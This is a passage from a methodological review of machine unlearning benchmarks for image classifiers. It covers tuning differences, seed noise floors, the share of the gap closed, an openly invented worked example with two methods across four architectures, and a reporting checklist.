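- Cadet and colleagues deleted 4,250 images and Li and colleagues 1,000.
- Cadet and colleagues held back 7,500 images for validation, which left less data for training and may help explain their lower test accuracies.
- Their original network classified 96% of its training images correctly, while the other study's network classified all of them correctly.
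- They averaged ten seeds, and Li and colleagues report no repeats.

The networks also differed in how well they fitted their training data, which could explain the results instead. Li and colleagues suspect, based on their Tiny-ImageNet results, that gradient-based methods work poorly on a network that fits its training data perfectly, because its gradients are close to zero.

Running time also differed between the studies. Masked Small Gradients, for example, ran for the equivalent of about 27 epochs of retraining in the tuned study and five in the other. The number of epochs is a setting, so tuning accounts for part of this difference. But longer running time doesn't fully explain the better forgetting. FCS and SalUn both forgot far more in the tuned study, even though FCS took a similar share of retraining time in both studies and SalUn took a smaller share after tuning. A clean test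 would run the published and tuned settings on the same original models, forget sets and seeds.

Differences between architectures can remain after equal tuning. Cadet and colleagues tuned every method separately on ResNet-18 and TinyViT. Repeated Noise Injection, a competition entry that adds noise to different layers while training on the retain set, was in the best group for resisting the population attack on all five ResNet-18 datasets but only two of the four TinyViT datasets. NegGrad+ was in that group on four ResNet-18 datasets and one TinyViT dataset. Poor tuning is less likely to explain these differences than if both architectures had used settings tuned on one.

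### Choosing settings and testing them

The best setting found in a search usually scores higher than its true level. If 300 settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the 300 will, on average, score about 1.4 points too high through luck alone. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes this bias.

Settings tuned to one forget set may not suit another, and fresh seeds don't fix this. Cadet and colleagues used validation images to tune for general accuracy and resistance to the attack, but they also tuned for accuracy on the same forget set they used in the final results. Their scores may therefore be somewhat better than the same settings would achieve on the next deletion request. A benchmark can avoid this by drawing one forget set for tuning and another for the final test, but it then needs a second group of retrained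 models.

All four measurements should also come from the same unlearned models. For the per-example attack U-LiRA, Cadet and colleagues trained networks for 91 epochs instead of 182 and retuned each method. The models that resisted the attack were therefore not the ones whose accuracy and speed appear in the main results. A method could be private under one group of settings and fast under another.

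### Seeds and the noise floor

The typical difference between two models retrained from different seeds is the *noise floor*, and no unlearning method can be expected to get closer to retraining than that. If the forget accuracy of retrained models has a standard deviation of $s$ and roughly follows a bell curve, the average absolute difference between two of them is

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 1.13\,s.$$

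If $s=0.8$ points, a study that compares one unlearned model with one retrained model would find a gap of 0.9 points on average, even if the unlearning method were perfect.

Averaging over seeds lowers the floor, but only if the study averages the scores first and then takes the gap. With $n$ unlearned and $m$ retrained models, and the same standard deviation for both, the standard error of that gap is

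$$s\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}.$$

For five of each and $s=0.8$, this is 0.51 points, so a gap of less than about one point is hard to distinguish from noise. If a study instead takes the absolute gap for each seed and averages those gaps, the result stays at 0.9 points however many seeds it uses. Averaging first can hide large differences between seeds. If the target is 88%, a method that scores 98% on one seed and 78% on another has a perfect average, so the standard deviation belongs next to the mean.

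Partohaghighi and colleagues measure distance to a retrained model with the same seed, and define the retrained model's own distance as zero. The distance between two retrained models would be a more realistic target, as with feature similarity.

The results tables of Cadet and colleagues give averages over ten initialisations without standard deviations, so readers cannot tell from them whether retention deviations of 0.07 and 0.08 really differ. The paper does record one severe kind of variation, because it counts a method as failing in a setting unless it produces a usable model from all ten original networks.

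| Method | Failed on ResNet-18 (of 5 datasets) | Failed on TinyViT (of 4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher forgetting | 5 | 4 |
| Influence-based update | 2 | 4 |
| EU-k | 4 | 0 |
| CF-k | 1 | 1 |
| SCRUB | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0 |

EU-k failed only on ResNet-18, while the influence-based update did worse on TinyViT. The other 12 methods never failed. These counts don't show whether a method fails on one seed in ten or on every seed, so a study should report the number of failed seeds. Leaving failures out of the average would make an unreliable method look good.

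Every method should start from the same original models. An original that happens to be unusually accurate then helps all of them, and comparing two methods seed by seed removes some of this random variation.

Distance from the retrained model's weights is not a useful measure of unlearning, even with many seeds. Li and colleagues found that, when forgetting part of one class, two methods produced networks at the same normalised distance, 0.0208. One network had a forget accuracy of 0% and the other 91.8%, against a target of 93.4%. Cadet and colleagues also found that distance between weights is a poor indicator of performance. They add that the distances are harder to compare because tuning gives different methods different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

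### Putting architectures on one scale

A two-point gap means different things on a network that had to move ten points and on one that had to move three. The *share of the gap closed* adjusts for this:

$$G=\frac{\text{original}-\text{unlearned}}{\text{original}-\text{retrained}},$$

where each term is a forget accuracy. This is oracle-gap recovery applied to the forget set, so higher is better only up to 1, which is a match with retraining.

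The ratio becomes unreliable when the original and retrained models score almost the same, which is most likely on easy datasets and with networks that memorise little. On MNIST, Cadet and colleagues report forget accuracies of 100% for the original ResNet-18 and 99% for the retrained one, so rounding alone could change $G$ from 0 to 1. If the retrained model scores higher than the original by chance, the denominator becomes negative and the ratio is meaningless.

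When $G$ is close to 1, its standard error is roughly the standard error of the gap divided by the denominator. One reasonable rule is to report $G$ only if the denominator is at least ten times the standard error of the gap, which keeps the uncertainty to about ±0.2. With the figures above, the original and retrained models would need to differ by at least five points.

A large denominator does not protect against general damage to the network. Masked Small Gradients has a $G$ of about 1.2 in both benchmarks. After tuning, its network correctly classified 100% of retained images and 85% of forgotten ones. With published settings, the figures were 88.0% and 87.9%, so the network had become less accurate on everything and still classified forgotten images about as accurately as retained ones. Retain accuracy must therefore be reported alongside $G$.

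### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Methods A and B are each used to unlearn the same 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images on four architectures. The results are averages over five fresh seeds, and every accuracy, including that of the membership inference attack, has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between seeds. A real study would also report test accuracy.

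| Measurement | Model | MLP | CNN | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | Original | 60 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| | Retrained | 58 | 66 | 92 | 90 |
| | Method A | 59 | 68 | 94 | 97 |
| | Method B | 57 | 65 | 89 | 91 |
| Retain accuracy | Retrained | 60 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| | Method A | 60 | 72 | 100 | 99 |
| | Method B | 58 | 70 | 97 | 97 |
| Attack accuracy | Retrained | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
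| | Method A | 50 | 51 | 52 | 57 |
| | Method B | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Speed-up | Method A | 12 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| | Method B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The next table gives each method's gaps to retraining and the share of the forget-accuracy gap it closes. On VGG, for example, method A closes (100 − 97)/(100 − 90) = 0.30 of the gap.

| Calculated value | Method | MLP | CNN | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
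| Forget-accuracy gap | A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of gap closed | A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| | B | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Retain-accuracy gap | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Attack gap | A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B's share of 1.50 on the MLP is weak evidence of a serious overshoot, because the excess is only one point divided by a two-point denominator. The standard error of the share is about 0.25, so neither A's 0.50 nor B's 1.50 is clearly different from 1. Averaging the shares across architectures would give this weak result a lot of influence, since the MLP contributes 0.50 of the 1.14 total of B's distances from 1.

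Two methods tested on the same architecture have the same denominator, so dividing by it never changes which one is closer to the target. The division is useful only for comparing results between architectures.

Rank agreement is the number of pairs of architectures on which the methods rank in the same order. On forget accuracy, the methods tie on the MLP, B leads on the CNN and VGG, and A leads on the ResNet. Only one of the three pairs without a tie agrees, which looks like a reversal between architectures. On retain accuracy and speed-up, A leads on every architecture, so all six pairs agree. On the membership inference attack, B leads on every architecture except the MLP, where the methods tie.

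The apparent reversal between the ResNet and the CNN is within the noise. A leads by one point on the ResNet and B leads by one point on the CNN, but two standard errors of the difference between the gaps come to about 1.8 points. On both networks, one method is above the target and the other is below it, so an error in the retrained average makes one gap look smaller and the other larger. Only VGG shows a clear difference between the methods, both in forget accuracy, where B leads by six points, and in the attack results.

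These numbers would support the conclusion that method A forgets too little on this VGG, while B gets close to the target but loses three points of retain accuracy. They would also support the claim that A preserves retain accuracy better and runs at least 1.8 times as fast as B on all four networks. They would not show that A is better at forgetting on ResNets, or that either method is better overall. They also would not show that VGG networks in general are difficult for A, because the study includes only one VGG, one dataset and one forget set.

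Agreement between architectures is weak evidence when there are only two methods. If their order on each network were a coin toss, they would still finish in the same order on all four one time in eight. The case for A on retain accuracy comes from differences of two or three points, twice the noise or more. With $k$ methods there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of methods to compare, and Kendall's tau summarises them for two architectures:

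$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{k(k-1)/2}.$$

A rank correlation runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are the same. With five methods, two random rankings have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly.

### Reporting checklist

- The image numbers in every split, how the authors chose the forget sets and how many they used.
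- The exact layers and number of weights in each architecture, its training recipe, and the accuracy of the original and retrained models on the forget, retain and test sets.
- The tuning budget, the range of settings searched and the final settings, for each method on each architecture.
- The data used for tuning, and whether the final forget set or its retrained model played any part in it.
- The number of seeds, with means, standard deviations and failed runs.
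- The noise floor for each architecture, from models retrained with different seeds.
- Raw forget, retain and test accuracy, attack success and running time for the same unlearned models, before any combined score.
- The attack used, and its result on the retrained models.
- The share of the gap closed, only where the denominator is large enough.
- Rankings for each architecture separately, with differences inside the noise marked as ties.
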